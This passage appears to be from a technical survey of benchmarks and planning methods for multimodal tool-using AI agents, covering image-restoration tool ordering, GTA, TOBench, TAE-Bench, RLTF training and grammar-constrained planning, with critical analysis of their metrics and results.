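JPEG marks are the blocky patterns that heavy compression leaves in a photo. With 20 images per pair, only the first two differences are large enough to take seriously. The first also conflicts with the reverse-order rule, which would enlarge the photo first because the rain was there before the photo lost resolution. In that order, rain remained in 63% of cases, compared with 26% when the rain remover ran first.

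The order with the better average can be worse at removing one of the defects. For rain and haze, removing the rain first left rain in 5% of cases and haze in 37%, while removing the haze first left rain in 25% and haze in 24%. Removing the haze first is therefore better for a user who mainly minds the haze, even though its average is worse.

In a separate test, the judge detected 98% of rain but only 65% of defocus blur and 52% of motion blur, so it probably missed many failed attempts at deblurring. The finding on rain is therefore the most reliable in the table.

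GPT-4 could not work out good tool orders without help. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues asked it whether to remove motion blur or JPEG artifacts first, its answer changed depending on which task they listed first. Its answers became much more consistent after they gave it a summary of the failure rates, including for some combinations that the summary didn't cover.

With this advice, GPT-4 ordered the repairs for 1,440 test images with 16 combinations of damage. For comparison, the system ran the same repairs in a different order. The planned order gave a better average LPIPS score, which measures visible difference from the original, for 15 of the 16 combinations. Most of the improvements were modest, and the order may not explain all of them, because AgenticIR picks a tool at each step and could pick a different one when the order changed.

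The choice of metric can change which tool order scores better. PSNR compares two images pixel by pixel, in decibels, and higher is better. For images with rain and low resolution, enlarging first gave a higher PSNR (21.59 against 20.42), but removing the rain first gave a better LPIPS score and lower failure rates. A benchmark that relied on PSNR would have rewarded enlarging first, even though that order left rain in the picture more often.

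### Varying order and model separately

An order can look good because the tools in it are good. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RestoreAgent*, separated the two. They had three denoisers for different noise levels, two tools for JPEG marks and one tool for each of four other repairs. For each image, they ran every possible chain, including chains that skipped a repair, and ranked the results on a combination of four metrics. They then trained a vision-language model on the best chains and replaced its choices with random ones, one at a time. The table gives the average position in the ranking as a percentage, so lower is better:

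| | Random tools for each repair | Trained model's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 34.7% | 26.1% |
| Trained model's order | 22.7% | 12.9% |

Only the order changes between the two rows, so order caused the improvement of 12 to 13 percentage points. Better tools added 9 to 10 points. A good order helps about as much with random tools as with well-chosen ones, so the two gains nearly add up.

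The results behind these averages vary widely by type of damage. Images with haze, rain, noise and JPEG artifacts had 287 possible chains. A random chain of the right repairs ranked 103rd on average. Choosing better tools improved the average rank to 73rd, and choosing a better order improved it to 17th. For images with only noise and JPEG artifacts, the order hardly mattered, which agrees with AgenticIR's finding that failure rates for that pair were equal in either order.

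No fixed order was best for every photo. Even when two photos had the same four kinds of damage, one could come out better with the denoiser run before the rain remover, and the other with the reverse order. An expert's fixed rules ranked at 22.1% and the expert's own choices for each image at 19.5%, both well behind the trained model. OpenAGI has a single plan per task, so it can't account for these differences between images.

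Chen and colleagues conclude that their system surpasses human experts, but they compared it with only one, who had more than five years of research experience. The model had also learned from over 23,000 examples chosen with the same combination of metrics used for the ranking. Their PSNR scores were almost equal, at 22.61 for the model and 22.51 for the expert.

### Trying every plan of up to four steps

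The experiments so far used each kind of repair at most once and only for damage that the photo had. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, dropped both limits. They had four tools, for noise, rain, haze and blur, and tried every plan of one to four steps on 120 damaged images. That makes

4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ = 340

plans per image. They called a plan high-performing if it was in the top tenth on at least three of five metrics, including at least one that used the original image and one that didn't. About 12 plans per image qualified. Of these, 60.0% used a tool for damage that wasn't there, and 77.6% used some tool more than once.

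The high percentages among the best plans are not evidence that repeated or unnecessary tools help in general, so they don't contradict the usual advice to match each tool to one kind of damage. Most of the 340 plans contain such tools. Only 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 plans use no tool twice, so 81% of all plans repeat a tool, slightly more than among the best ones. For an image with two kinds of damage, 91% of all plans include an unnecessary tool, and for one with three kinds, 65% do.

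Zhu, Xie and colleagues offer two better comparisons. On 66.3% of the images, the best plan with an unnecessary tool beat the best plan without one, although there were usually many more plans with an unnecessary tool. Removing the repeated steps from high-performing plans lowered their average position from 54th to 65th. Some decline was likely, since almost any change to a plan picked for its success will make it worse. The data still show that some of the best plans include a step that no human would have written down. A comparison with a reference plan would mark that step as a mistake, and OpenAGI's ban on using an expert twice would exclude many such plans.

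*OPERA* also includes a planner that learned by trial and error, with the quality of the final image as the main part of its reward. After training, the planner removed noise first in 89.5% of noisy images, and removed rain before haze in 75.1% of images with both. Removing rain before haze was also the better order in AgenticIR's trials. *Restore-R1* (2025) similarly uses feedback from a multimodal model to teach a lightweight agent which tools to use and in what order.

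The planner was tested on AgenticIR's 1,440 images alongside earlier systems. These are the results for images with three kinds of damage:

| System | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MANIQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticIR | 18.82 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Multi-Agent Image Restoration | 19.42 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 4KAgent | 19.77 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| OPERA, trained planner only | 20.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
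| OPERA, trained planner and tools | 23.04 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The first four systems differ in their tools as well as their planning, so their scores don't isolate the effect of a better plan. With its original tools, OPERA had a higher PSNR but a worse LPIPS than all three older systems.

The last two rows make a cleaner comparison. Retraining the tools to work in sequence, each on images that the others had already altered, added 2.29 decibels and cut LPIPS by more than a third. That is a bigger improvement than any earlier system achieved over another by planning differently. But LPIPS was part of the training target, and MANIQA, which was not part of it and measures quality without the original image, fell slightly. The retrained tools probably restore photos better, but by less than the LPIPS figures suggest.

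### When the next step depends on a result

Every plan in *m&m's* is a fixed sequence that the controller can write before it runs any tools. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some requests don't work this way. A user might, for example, upload a photo of a street sign and ask for a translation if the sign isn't in English, or a summary if it is. The controller has to read the sign before it can choose the next tool. Planning all at once did better in *m&m's* partly because none of its requests let a step-by-step planner benefit from seeing earlier results.

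Restoration comes closer, because a controller can inspect the photo after each repair. AgenticIR does this and tries another tool if the damage is still visible. Without these checks, its average LPIPS (lower is better) rose from 0.308 to 0.328 on the first group of test images. It can also undo a repair and try a different order, but this helped less consistently. RestoreAgent normally plans all its repairs in advance. When Chen and colleagues let it replan after every step, its average rank on one set of images improved from 5.7 to 4.5, but its quality score rose only from 6.35 to 6.38.

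Zhu, Xie and colleagues argue for the opposite approach. A repair that makes the photo look better now can make the next repair harder, so a controller that judges each step separately may miss the best sequence of repairs. This is plausible, but OPERA's higher PSNR doesn't prove it, because the systems that plan step by step also differ from it in models, tools and training.

Even in restoration, the goal is a clean photo whatever the intermediate images look like, so a failed repair changes only the steps needed to get there. The language of the street sign, by contrast, determines what the user wants done.

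## Realistic tasks with working tools

Language models or templates produced most of the requests in OpenAGI, TaskBench and *m&m's*. Users tend to upload a picture, ask for what they want and leave the steps to the agent. The second step often depends on what the picture contains, as it does with the street sign. *GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), short for General Tool Agents, is a benchmark of 229 such requests, written by people and paired with real images, with 14 working tools.

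### How people wrote GTA's requests

GTA began with 15 example requests from experts, each with one or two images. Annotators then wrote variations on every example. Most variations kept the tools and changed the situation, while others replaced, added or removed a tool. In one example, the user supplies photos of a table and a menu and asks what the beer on the table costs. A variation shows some eggs and a recipe, and the user asks how many boxes of eggs are needed for twelve servings. Both requests require counting, reading and multiplying, so GTA's 229 requests contain fewer than 229 distinct planning problems.

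GTA's requests could not name a tool or list the steps. Wang and colleagues rejected "please describe the image for me" because it points to the image description tool. They contrast GTA's requests with one from *m&m's* in which the user wants an illustration, then the objects in it identified, then labels added. A typical GTA request is to turn a table into a chart of the same type as one in an example image. The controller has to work out that it must read the table, identify the example's chart type, and write code to draw the new chart.

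The 14 tools fall into four groups:

| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| Perception | Read text, describe an image, find an object, describe part of an image |
| Operation | Draw a box, add text, search Google |
| Logic | Calculate, plot, read an equation, solve an equation, count objects |
| Creativity | Generate an image, change an image's style |

Most requests need only a few tool calls. The reference solutions for the 229 requests contain 557 calls, or about 2.4 per request, and 147 of the requests need exactly two different tools.

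Choosing tools may also have been easier than the full list of 14 suggests, because the controllers may have been given only the tools in each request's reference solution. In one published example of an error, Llama-3-8B repeated its instructions instead of answering, and the repeated text listed only a calculator and an object counter, though the model may have left out other tools.

### A worked request

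In one request, a 23-year-old woman uploads a photo of an orange and asks how many grams of the fruit would meet the recommended US intake of vitamin C for 2021. She suggests looking at Wikipedia and the National Institutes of Health. The reference solution goes as follows:

| Step | Tool | Input | What the controller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image description | The photo | The fruit is an orange |
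| 2 | Google Search | Vitamin C in oranges | 53 mg per 100 g |
| 3 | Google Search | Recommended intake | 75 mg for women, 90 mg for men |
| 4 | Calculator | 75 / 53 × 100 | 141.5 |

The correct answer is 142 grams. A controller that missed the word "female" and used the figure for men would get 170 grams, and every tool call would still run without an error.

HuggingGPT's placeholders would not be enough for this request. A placeholder could carry the word "orange" from the first step into a search, but the controller must read the search results to find the number the calculator needs. GTA therefore has the controller make one call at a time and read each result before continuing.

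Wang and colleagues needed answers that would stay correct, so annotators had to tie searches to a year, a website or an organisation. This is why the woman names her sources, which few real users would do. The annotators also solved every request with the actual tools and discarded any where a tool misread the image, a filter similar to the one in *m&m's*.

For the 156 requests with a fixed answer, a program checks that the response contains certain phrases and omits others. Another 16 requests have open answers, such as the explanation of a joke, and are scored by the response's cosine similarity to the closest of three human answers. At least one fixed answer is doubtful. In a printed example, the question is which microwave buttons to press to heat food for two minutes. The stored answer is the one-minute button once, the ten-second button three times and then start, which adds up to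 90 seconds unless the start button adds another 30.

### Single steps and whole tasks

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models in two ways. In the single-step test, the controller receives the request and the first few steps of the reference solution, and has to write the next step. No tools run, and an early mistake can't spoil the later steps. In the full test, the controller calls the tools itself and has to reach an answer. These are some of the results, all for models from 2023 and 2024 that are now history:

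| Controller | Valid step | Right tool | Right arguments | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 85% | 61% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 70% | 35% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 43% | 21% | 24% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65% | 54% | 18% | 23% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 49% | 25% | 8% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | 48% | 37% | 4% | 8% |

GPT-4 answered fewer than half of the requests correctly, and every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered fewer than a quarter. Across models, the score for arguments was the most closely related to the final result, and Wang and colleagues conclude that arguments were the main bottleneck.

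The argument score is probably too strict, though. If GPT-4 had a 38% chance of getting each call right, and any wrong call ruined the answer, it would have solved about

0.38^2.4 ≈ 0.10,

or 10% of the requests. It solved 47%, so many of the calls that differed from the reference must have worked. A search for "vitamin C orange" and a search for "how much vitamin C is in an orange" find much the same pages.

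GPT-4 often failed because it didn't call a tool. Of its 62 errors in a closer analysis, 31 were responses with reasoning but no tool call, and in 24 it asked the user for more information. On the beer request, it asked which image showed the menu, although it could have run the image description tool on both. A real user could have answered in a few seconds, but GTA has no user to reply, so even a harmless question counts as a failure.

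### Pictures that nobody looks at

The other 57 requests ask for an image. In one, the user supplies a map and wants a circle around the highest-rated restaurant. In another, the user wants a picture of a boy in a T-shirt that matches the colour of a girl's top. Wang and colleagues score the calls and not the pictures. If the reference solution uses *n* tools that make or change an image, the score is

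*s* = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ [tool *i* was called] × similarity(reference arguments, controller's arguments),

where the bracket is 1 if the controller called the tool and 0 if it didn't. If the girl's top is pink and the controller asks the image generator for a boy in a pink T-shirt, it gets full marks even if the generator draws a red one. This is fair to the controller, but it means that GTA requests images without testing whether the user would get a good one.

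Wang and colleagues report a score for the 172 requests with text answers and a combined score for all 229, from which the image score follows:

image score = (229 × combined score − 172 × text score) / 57.

GPT-4 scored about 40% on images, not far below its 47% on text. Seven of the eleven open models scored zero on images, so their combined scores reflect only text. Claude 3 Opus has a published combined score of 14.47%, but its text answers alone would have given it 17.6%, so the published figures must contain a mistake. Mistral-Large's figures have the same problem.

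### GTA-2 and longer workflows

GTA's tasks take a few tool calls and have a short answer. *GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps those tasks and adds long workflows that end in a finished product. The subjects include data analysis, teaching, planning, creative design, marketing strategy and research, according to the benchmark's code repository, OpenCompass' *GTA*. People helped collect and rewrite the tasks from real workflows.

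A marketing strategy has no single correct answer, so a grader can't check it against a list of required phrases. GTA-2 instead divides each objective into sub-goals, and divides those again until a grader can verify each one. If a user wants a sales report with a chart, for example, the grader could check whether the report contains a chart, whether the chart covers the right months and whether its values match the spreadsheet. These nested checkpoints also show how far a failed attempt got. However, somebody has to decide in advance what a good report contains, so an unexpected but useful report may miss some checkpoints.

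In an April 2026 study, the top models completed 14.39% of the workflows, and frontier models still solved fewer than half of the original GTA tasks. Newer models have appeared since, so these figures don't reliably show what agents can do now.

These scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the model's calls to the tools, returns the results and decides when to stop. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that advanced harnesses such as Manus and OpenClaw substantially improved workflow completion. Manus is a complete product, so its advantage may come from its tools or from how long it keeps working, as well as from better planning software. The repository's sample configuration for GTA-2 stops the agent after ten turns, which may be too few for a long workflow. If the published tests used the same limit, some agents may have failed because they ran out of turns.

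Scores on the original GTA requests also vary with the setup. Wizwand's *Multimodal tool-use on GTA*, a web page that collects published results, listed GPT-4o at 57.1% and GPT-5 at 60.9% in March 2026. Wang, Ma and colleagues had measured GPT-4o at 41.5% in 2024. The newer results include how often the controller's code runs, so the controller apparently wrote programs to call the tools. The exact version of GPT-4o, its access to the images and the scoring may have changed too. GPT-4o scored almost 16 points higher in the newer setup, where GPT-5 beat it by less than 4. Scores in papers that use GTA to test new training methods, such as *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) and *ReGRPO* (2026), are therefore comparable only with others from the same setup.

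To separate the model's effect from the harness's, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. InternLM's *WildClawBench* runs the same 60 tasks under four harnesses, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, and also ranks models within a single harness. A user picking a model needs the ranking within one harness, but a user choosing a finished agent would learn more from a test of the whole system.

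### TOBench and checking one's own work

Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that agents did better on GTA-2 when they received feedback based on the checkpoints. Real users don't supply checkpoints, so an agent normally has to find its own mistakes. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with tasks that require an agent to make something, look at the result and correct it.

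TOBench has 100 tasks and 324 tools. In 67 tasks, the agent works in a service such as travel, insurance or medicine, and in the other 33 it creates things like advertisements, office documents and game images. The inputs include documents, spreadsheets, photos, audio and video. Many of these tasks, unlike GTA's image requests, end with a file that a grader inspects.

In one task, a hotel needs a welcome presentation. The agent has to study a template, design slides that follow its layout, generate suitable images, and check that the finished slides are consistent and attractive. A sensible agent would go through these steps:

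1. Open the template and examine its layout.
2. Generate an image and look at it, and try again if it doesn't suit the hotel.
3. Put the text and images on the slides.
4. Convert the slides into pictures, since the presentation file itself won't reveal every overlap.
5. Look at the pictures, fix any faults and convert the slides again.

Many agents stop after the third step. Liu and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent made a presentation with overlapping layout elements and never looked at it. Other agents read the file's properties instead of viewing the result.

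Each task has its own grading program, which a language model helped to write and a person reviewed. Some checks are ordinary code, such as whether a file has the right format. Others use a model that accepts images to judge the appearance of the result, or repeat a web query to confirm a fact. If task *i* has *m* checks and *eᵢⱼ* is 1 when the agent passes check *j*, the score is

*Sᵢ* = *eᵢ*₁ × *eᵢ*₂ × … × *eᵢₘ*.

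A single failed check therefore makes the score zero. If a task had eight checks and an agent had an independent 90% chance of passing each, the agent would pass all eight in 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of attempts. So an agent with a success rate of around 40% may still get most of the details right. The strict rule makes sense for a presentation that goes straight to a guest, but less so for a draft that a colleague will edit.

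| Controller (first half of 2026) | Customer service (67) | Creation (33) | All tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27 | 14 | 41% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 11 | 32% | $2.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 10 | 32% | $2.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 30% | $3.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 7 | 22% | $0.58 |
| People | | | 94% | |

The middle columns give the number of tasks solved, calculated from the published percentages. Qwen3.5-Plus did best, at a fourteenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so Qwen's nine-point lead could partly be luck. Luck can't explain the gap of more than 50 points between every model and people. No model in the study solved more than 3 of the 23 tasks that Liu and colleagues class as hard.

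If people passed 94% of the tasks, the grading programs can't have wrongly rejected good work on more than about 6%. The human score doesn't limit how much bad work they could have wrongly accepted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that code can miss subtle faults and that the judging model may be biased.

Liu and colleagues cut roughly 200 collected cases to 100 tasks because some tools were too unreliable to complete the rest. Tasks that use live weather or financial data need grading soon after the agent finishes, before the right answer changes. The researchers had to work out manually why agents failed, and they sorted the errors into wrong tools, wrong arguments, misread images or recordings, missing checks, and problems that weren't the agent's fault. Stronger models made fewer mistakes in calling tools, so a larger share of their failures came from misreading the material or not checking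 the result.

### Which benchmarks ask for more than text

TOBench is unusual in requiring agents to generate new media. Of the 13 earlier benchmarks Liu and colleagues compare it with, only the video benchmark UniVA does the same. Several of the others, including M³-Bench, accept images, but an agent can complete their tasks by answering a question or changing the state of some software. A high score on them is therefore little evidence that an agent could colourise a photo or lay out a slide. The comparison did not include GTA.

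Three of the benchmarks described here differ as follows. TAE-Bench is the benchmark from *Beyond Task Success*, published in November 2026.

| | GTA | TOBench | TAE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input besides the request | Images | Documents, images, audio, video | Documents, spreadsheets, images, audio, code |
| Tasks | 229 | 100 | 191 |
| Tools | 14 | 324 | 27 |
| Typical number of calls | 2.4 (reference) | 28 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 17 (GPT-6 Astra) |
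| Output | Text or images | Text, documents, images, other media | Answers, files or a changed state |
| Grading of the output | Phrases and similarity; images never inspected | Code and a model that views the result | Code only |

Agent-X has more tasks than any of these. *MATRIX* (2025), a paper on training agents, describes it as 828 tasks that require detailed reasoning at each step, in six environments including web browsing, driving and sports. Like AgentVista and VisualToolBench, it gives the agent a set of tools that the researchers chose.

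*MM-ToolSandBox* criticises GTA for having few tools and for being stateless, so that one call doesn't affect the next, as with a calculator. With a stateful tool such as a calendar, an agent that books the wrong hour has to move the appointment before it can use that hour for something else. When the simulated user changes the request midway, the agent may also have to revise work that was correct when it was done.

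### TAE-Bench and the newest models

Most of these benchmarks count a task as solved however many calls the agent made. TAE-Bench also measures how many of those calls contributed to the result. For example, an agent auditing an expense claim might compare a spreadsheet, a photo of a receipt and a policy document. It could reach the same decision by reading each file once or by reopening the files many times.

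For each task, several people worked out a solution independently. The researchers combined what they had found into an evidence graph, a network of facts, intermediate results and final states that an agent may need, with a check for each. A call counts as effective if it's the first to establish one of these items, or if a call that did so used its output. Repeated, failed and irrelevant calls don't count. For a solved task with *T* calls, of which *U* were effective, the effective interaction rate is

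*η* = *U* / *T*.

In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol needed three calls and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed fifteen. Each made two effective calls, for rates of 67% and 13%. An agent can establish the same fact with any suitable tool, so the method is more tolerant than M³-Bench, which matches a call only with calls to the same tool.

Every model uses the same harness. The benchmark has 148 routine tasks, which follow given rules, and 43 strategic ones, in which the agent must discover a pattern or test competing explanations. In a strategic task, for instance, the agent has to identify which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. These are some of the results for November 2026:

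| Controller | Routine tasks solved (148) | Strategic tasks solved (43) | All tasks | Calls per routine task | Calls per strategic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 28 | 87% | 14.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 138 | 26 | 86% | 18.6 | 24.8 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 134 | 28 | 85% | 32.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 138 | 22 | 84% | 14.9 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 130 | 26 | 82% | 17.8 | 34.2 |
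| Gemini 4 Argon | 124 | 17 | 74% | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 7 | 42% | 40.0 | 74.4 |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the 27 models, but the differences among the leaders are small. It solved 166 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Terra solved 164. Both solved 158 of the same tasks, so together they solved 172, and both failed the other 19. The routine tasks are no longer hard for the best models, but they could still improve somewhat on the strategic ones.

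Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was tested on both TOBench and TAE-Bench. It solved 30% of the tasks on TOBench, two points behind Claude Opus 4.6. On TAE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the TOBench scores probably understate what the models of late 2026 could do on that benchmark. The size of the gap is hard to estimate, because a model can improve at auditing receipts without learning to look at the slides it makes.

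Kimi-K3.1-Pro matched GPT-6 Astra on strategic tasks but used more than twice as many calls, and the number of calls isn't the only cost. In an audit of 32 receipts, four models all reached the right result in different ways:

| Controller | Calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

A round is one response from the language model, which can contain several calls. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and so needed few calls. GPT-6.1 Terra read each receipt separately but requested all 32 readings in two rounds. Across the benchmark, the number of rounds was a better predictor of how much text a model processed than the number of calls. This affects cost because model providers usually charge by the amount of text.

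This level of detail keeps the benchmark small. Its 191 tasks have an average of 62 items of evidence each, and designing the tasks, building the graphs and running the tests cost about $12,000, or $63 per task. Only 43 of the tasks are strategic, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 65% on them has a standard error of about 7 points.

The records can show where an agent went wrong, but someone has to read them. In a geometry puzzle, the agent had to identify a mesh from a picture. Kimi-K3 mapped the visible part and found only one shortest route between two points. It then submitted a type of mesh for which it had calculated 2,002 such routes, and failed after 64 calls. Kimi-K3.1-Pro built three candidate meshes and projected each onto the picture. One matched to within about 2 pixels and the others were off by about 13, so it chose the closest match and solved the puzzle in 35 calls. Only 8 of those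 calls received credit under the evidence graph, but some of the others may have helped, because a graph made in advance can leave out useful exploration.

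## Training and constraining models with benchmark scores

Researchers can also use an automatic score to train the controller. If one plan for a noisy photo scores 0.7 and another scores 0.45, training can make the controller more likely to write the first. Ge and colleagues trained three open models this way on OpenAGI's tasks and called the method reinforcement learning from task feedback, or RLTF. They also restricted what the models could write, so that a plan couldn't name a tool that doesn't exist. This restriction can also raise scores, but it doesn't change the model itself.

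### How RLTF works

Ge and colleagues first fine-tuned each model, which means they trained it to reproduce human-written plans for about a tenth of the tasks. RLTF started from the fine-tuned model and went as follows:

1. The controller reads a task description and writes a plan.
2. OpenAGI runs the plan on the task's damaged samples.
3. The resulting score becomes the reward, *R*.
4. The training program subtracts *b*, a moving average of earlier rewards.
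5. If *R* is above *b*, the program adjusts the model to make that plan more probable. If *R* is below *b*, it makes the plan less probable.

There is no usable formula for how a small change in the model would change the score, because the score comes from running separate expert models. Ge and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that needs only the reward and the probability of the plan. It estimates the direction of improvement as

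∇*J*(Φ) ≈ (1/*N*) Σₜ ∇log *P*(*s*ₜ | Φ) · (*R*ₜ − *b*),

where Φ stands for the model's parameters, *J* for the expected reward, *N* for the number of training tasks, and *s*ₜ for the plan written for task *t*.

Suppose the controller must caption a noisy photo and considers only two plans. It denoises first with a probability of 20% and captions the photo directly with a probability of 80%. Let a single parameter *x* control the choice, with *P*(denoise) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so that *x* starts at −1.386. The controller happens to denoise and scores 0.7, and the moving average is 0.5. The gradient of log *P* is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so with a step size of 1,

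*x* = −1.386 + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = −1.226,

which raises the probability of denoising to 22.7%. The table adds the case in which the controller captions directly and scores 0.45, and shows what would happen without the moving average:

| Plan tried | Score | New chance of denoising | Same, without the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise, caption | 0.70 | 22.7% | 30.4% |
| Caption | 0.45 | 20.2% | 18.6% |

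If the average isn't subtracted, even a poor plan becomes more probable whenever the controller tries it, as long as its score is positive. The good plan gains more per attempt, so over many attempts *x* moves by the same average amount (0.04) with or without the subtraction. Subtracting the average makes the individual steps less erratic.

A single average works poorly for OpenAGI because its metrics have different ranges. A good picture for a text-to-image task scores only about 0.3, so if the average is 0.5, the update makes even a perfect plan for that task less probable. A failed plan scores 0, and the update reduces its probability more strongly, so training should still favour the perfect plan in the long run, but with more noise.

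### RLTF's gains on OpenAGI

RLTF improved on fine-tuning for all three models. OpenAGI's overall score gives two text-to-image tasks as much weight as 168 text tasks, so the table also shows the scores weighted by task count:

| Controller (2023) | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | RLTF | Few-shot, weighted | Fine-tuned, weighted | RLTF, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.1817 | 0.2967 | 0.3735 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
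| Vicuna-7B | 0.1428 | 0.2239 | 0.3018 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.0829 | 0.2105 | 0.2544 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

RLTF still improves on fine-tuning after the change of weights, but fine-tuning itself no longer always helps. Flan-T5-Large had a text score of 0.2488 with a few examples in its prompt, 0 after fine-tuning and 0.0655 after RLTF. It would have done better on most of OpenAGI's tasks with the examples and no training.

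The gains also look fragile. Li and colleagues reran RLTF for *Formal-LLM* and got quite different scores. LLaMA-2-13B's text score was 0.1611, down from 0.2401 in the original. Its unweighted mean over the three metrics was 0.31, barely above the 0.30 that Ge and colleagues had reported for fine-tuning alone. Flan-T5-Large's text score was 0.3327, five times the original. Slightly different tools may explain some of this, but with so few test tasks, one or two changed plans can change a score a lot.

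Even a solid gain would be weak evidence that a model can handle new kinds of request. Ge and colleagues drew about 18 training tasks and about 18 test tasks from the same grid of templates. If 18 tasks are picked at random, the chance that none involves a noisy photo is less than one in 100,000, and the chance that none has a masked word is about 1%. A trained controller has therefore almost certainly practised with each repair tool, and the test tasks are new combinations of familiar words. Learning to handle those combinations from 18 tasks is an achievement for a small model. But Ge and colleagues didn't add an unfamiliar tool or reword the requests, so the gain could come from learning OpenAGI's vocabulary.

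### Restricting what the model can write

Ge and colleagues used constrained generation alongside RLTF. A language model writes text in small pieces, using probabilities to choose each one. They stored the expert names in a prefix tree, in which every path spells out one name, and blocked any piece that did not continue a path in the tree. After "Text", for example, the model could choose only "Summarization" or "Generation". After the model finished a name, the program built a new tree from the unused experts that accept that expert's output type.

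For tasks with two inputs, Ge and colleagues adapted beam search, a method that develops several partial answers side by side and normally selects one of them. They instead treated the partial answers as parallel branches, one for the image and one for the text.

Ge and colleagues describe this constraint as part of RLTF but not of fine-tuning, so comparing the two does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the constraint. The constraint also does not ensure valid plans. In Li and colleagues' tests, only 24% to 47% of plans from RLTF-trained models were valid, probably because the constraint checks each link in a chain but not its ends. A chain can therefore finish with German text when the user wanted a photo.

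### Formal-LLM's grammar

Li and colleagues closed those gaps with a context-free grammar, a set of replacement rules like those that define programming languages. Two of the rules are

*I* → *A I* | *C T*

*T* → *B I* | *D T* | *E I T* | *F T T*

where *I* is an image and *T* a text. The first rule allows two ways to obtain an image: apply an image repair tool (*A*) to another image, or give a text to the image generator (*C*). In the second, *B* stands for tools that turn images into text, *D* for tools that turn text into text, and *E* and *F* for the two question answering tools, which need two inputs each. Every task adds its own rules for the ends of the plan. For the German caption, the plan must produce a text, and the only input is the user's photo.

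The controller never sees this notation. A program converts the grammar into a pushdown automaton, a simple machine with a stack of items that it still has to obtain, and uses it to put multiple-choice questions to the controller. Planning runs backwards from the result:

1. The stack holds a text. The controller chooses the translator, which needs a text.
2. To get that text, it chooses the captioner, which needs an image.
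3. To get that image, it chooses the colouriser, which needs another image.
4. To get that one, it chooses the denoiser.
5. For the denoiser's input, it chooses the uploaded photo, and the stack is empty.

If the controller chooses a question answering tool for images, the automaton adds both an image and a text to the stack and processes them in turn, which produces a branching plan. Each tool can appear only once, so the controller can run out of suitable tools. If it does, the program returns to the last step with an untried option. Because the controller answers with a number, the method also works with commercial models that don't let outsiders control how they generate text.

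The grammar guarantees that a plan fits the types, but a valid plan may still not make sense. Li and colleagues give an example of a valid plan for naming the objects in a blurry greyscale photo. It classifies the photo, colourises the original, and then gives the class label to the visual question answering model as if it were a question, without ever removing the blur.

### What the grammar adds and what the model adds

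With the grammar, every plan for OpenAGI's tasks was valid, compared with 53% of GPT-4's plans without examples and 76% with them. The scores below are unweighted means of the three metrics. The first column comes from Ge and colleagues' zero-shot tests.

| Controller (2023) | Zero-shot | With grammar | With grammar and RLTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
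| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| Claude 2 | 0.21 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.53 | Not tested |

The grammar raised scores by 0.28 to 0.48, while the best and worst models using it differed by only 0.12. Flan-T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, wrote nothing usable on its own but came within 0.05 of GPT-4 with the grammar. Most of these scores therefore come from the grammar and the expert models. Li and colleagues don't report a score for a program that chooses at random under the grammar, which would also write valid plans every time and would show how much the controller's choices add.

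Part of the grammar's advantage is that its multiple-choice questions list the available tools at every step, while the basic zero-shot prompt lists none. When Ge and colleagues described the tools in the prompt, GPT-4's text score rose from 0.21 to 0.56, higher than the 0.51 it reached with the grammar. GPT-3.5's score rose only to 0.30, compared with 0.64 with the grammar. Apparently, the descriptions were enough for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 also needed help combining the tools.

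Comparing the last two columns tests RLTF more fairly than the original experiment did, because the grammar applies to both. RLTF added between 0.04 and 0.09, close to the gains that Ge and colleagues reported over fine-tuning, so the models probably learn something from the reward. But the improvement was uneven. Vicuna-7B's photo score rose from 0.59 to 0.86 while its text score fell slightly, and LLaMA-2-13B showed the opposite pattern.

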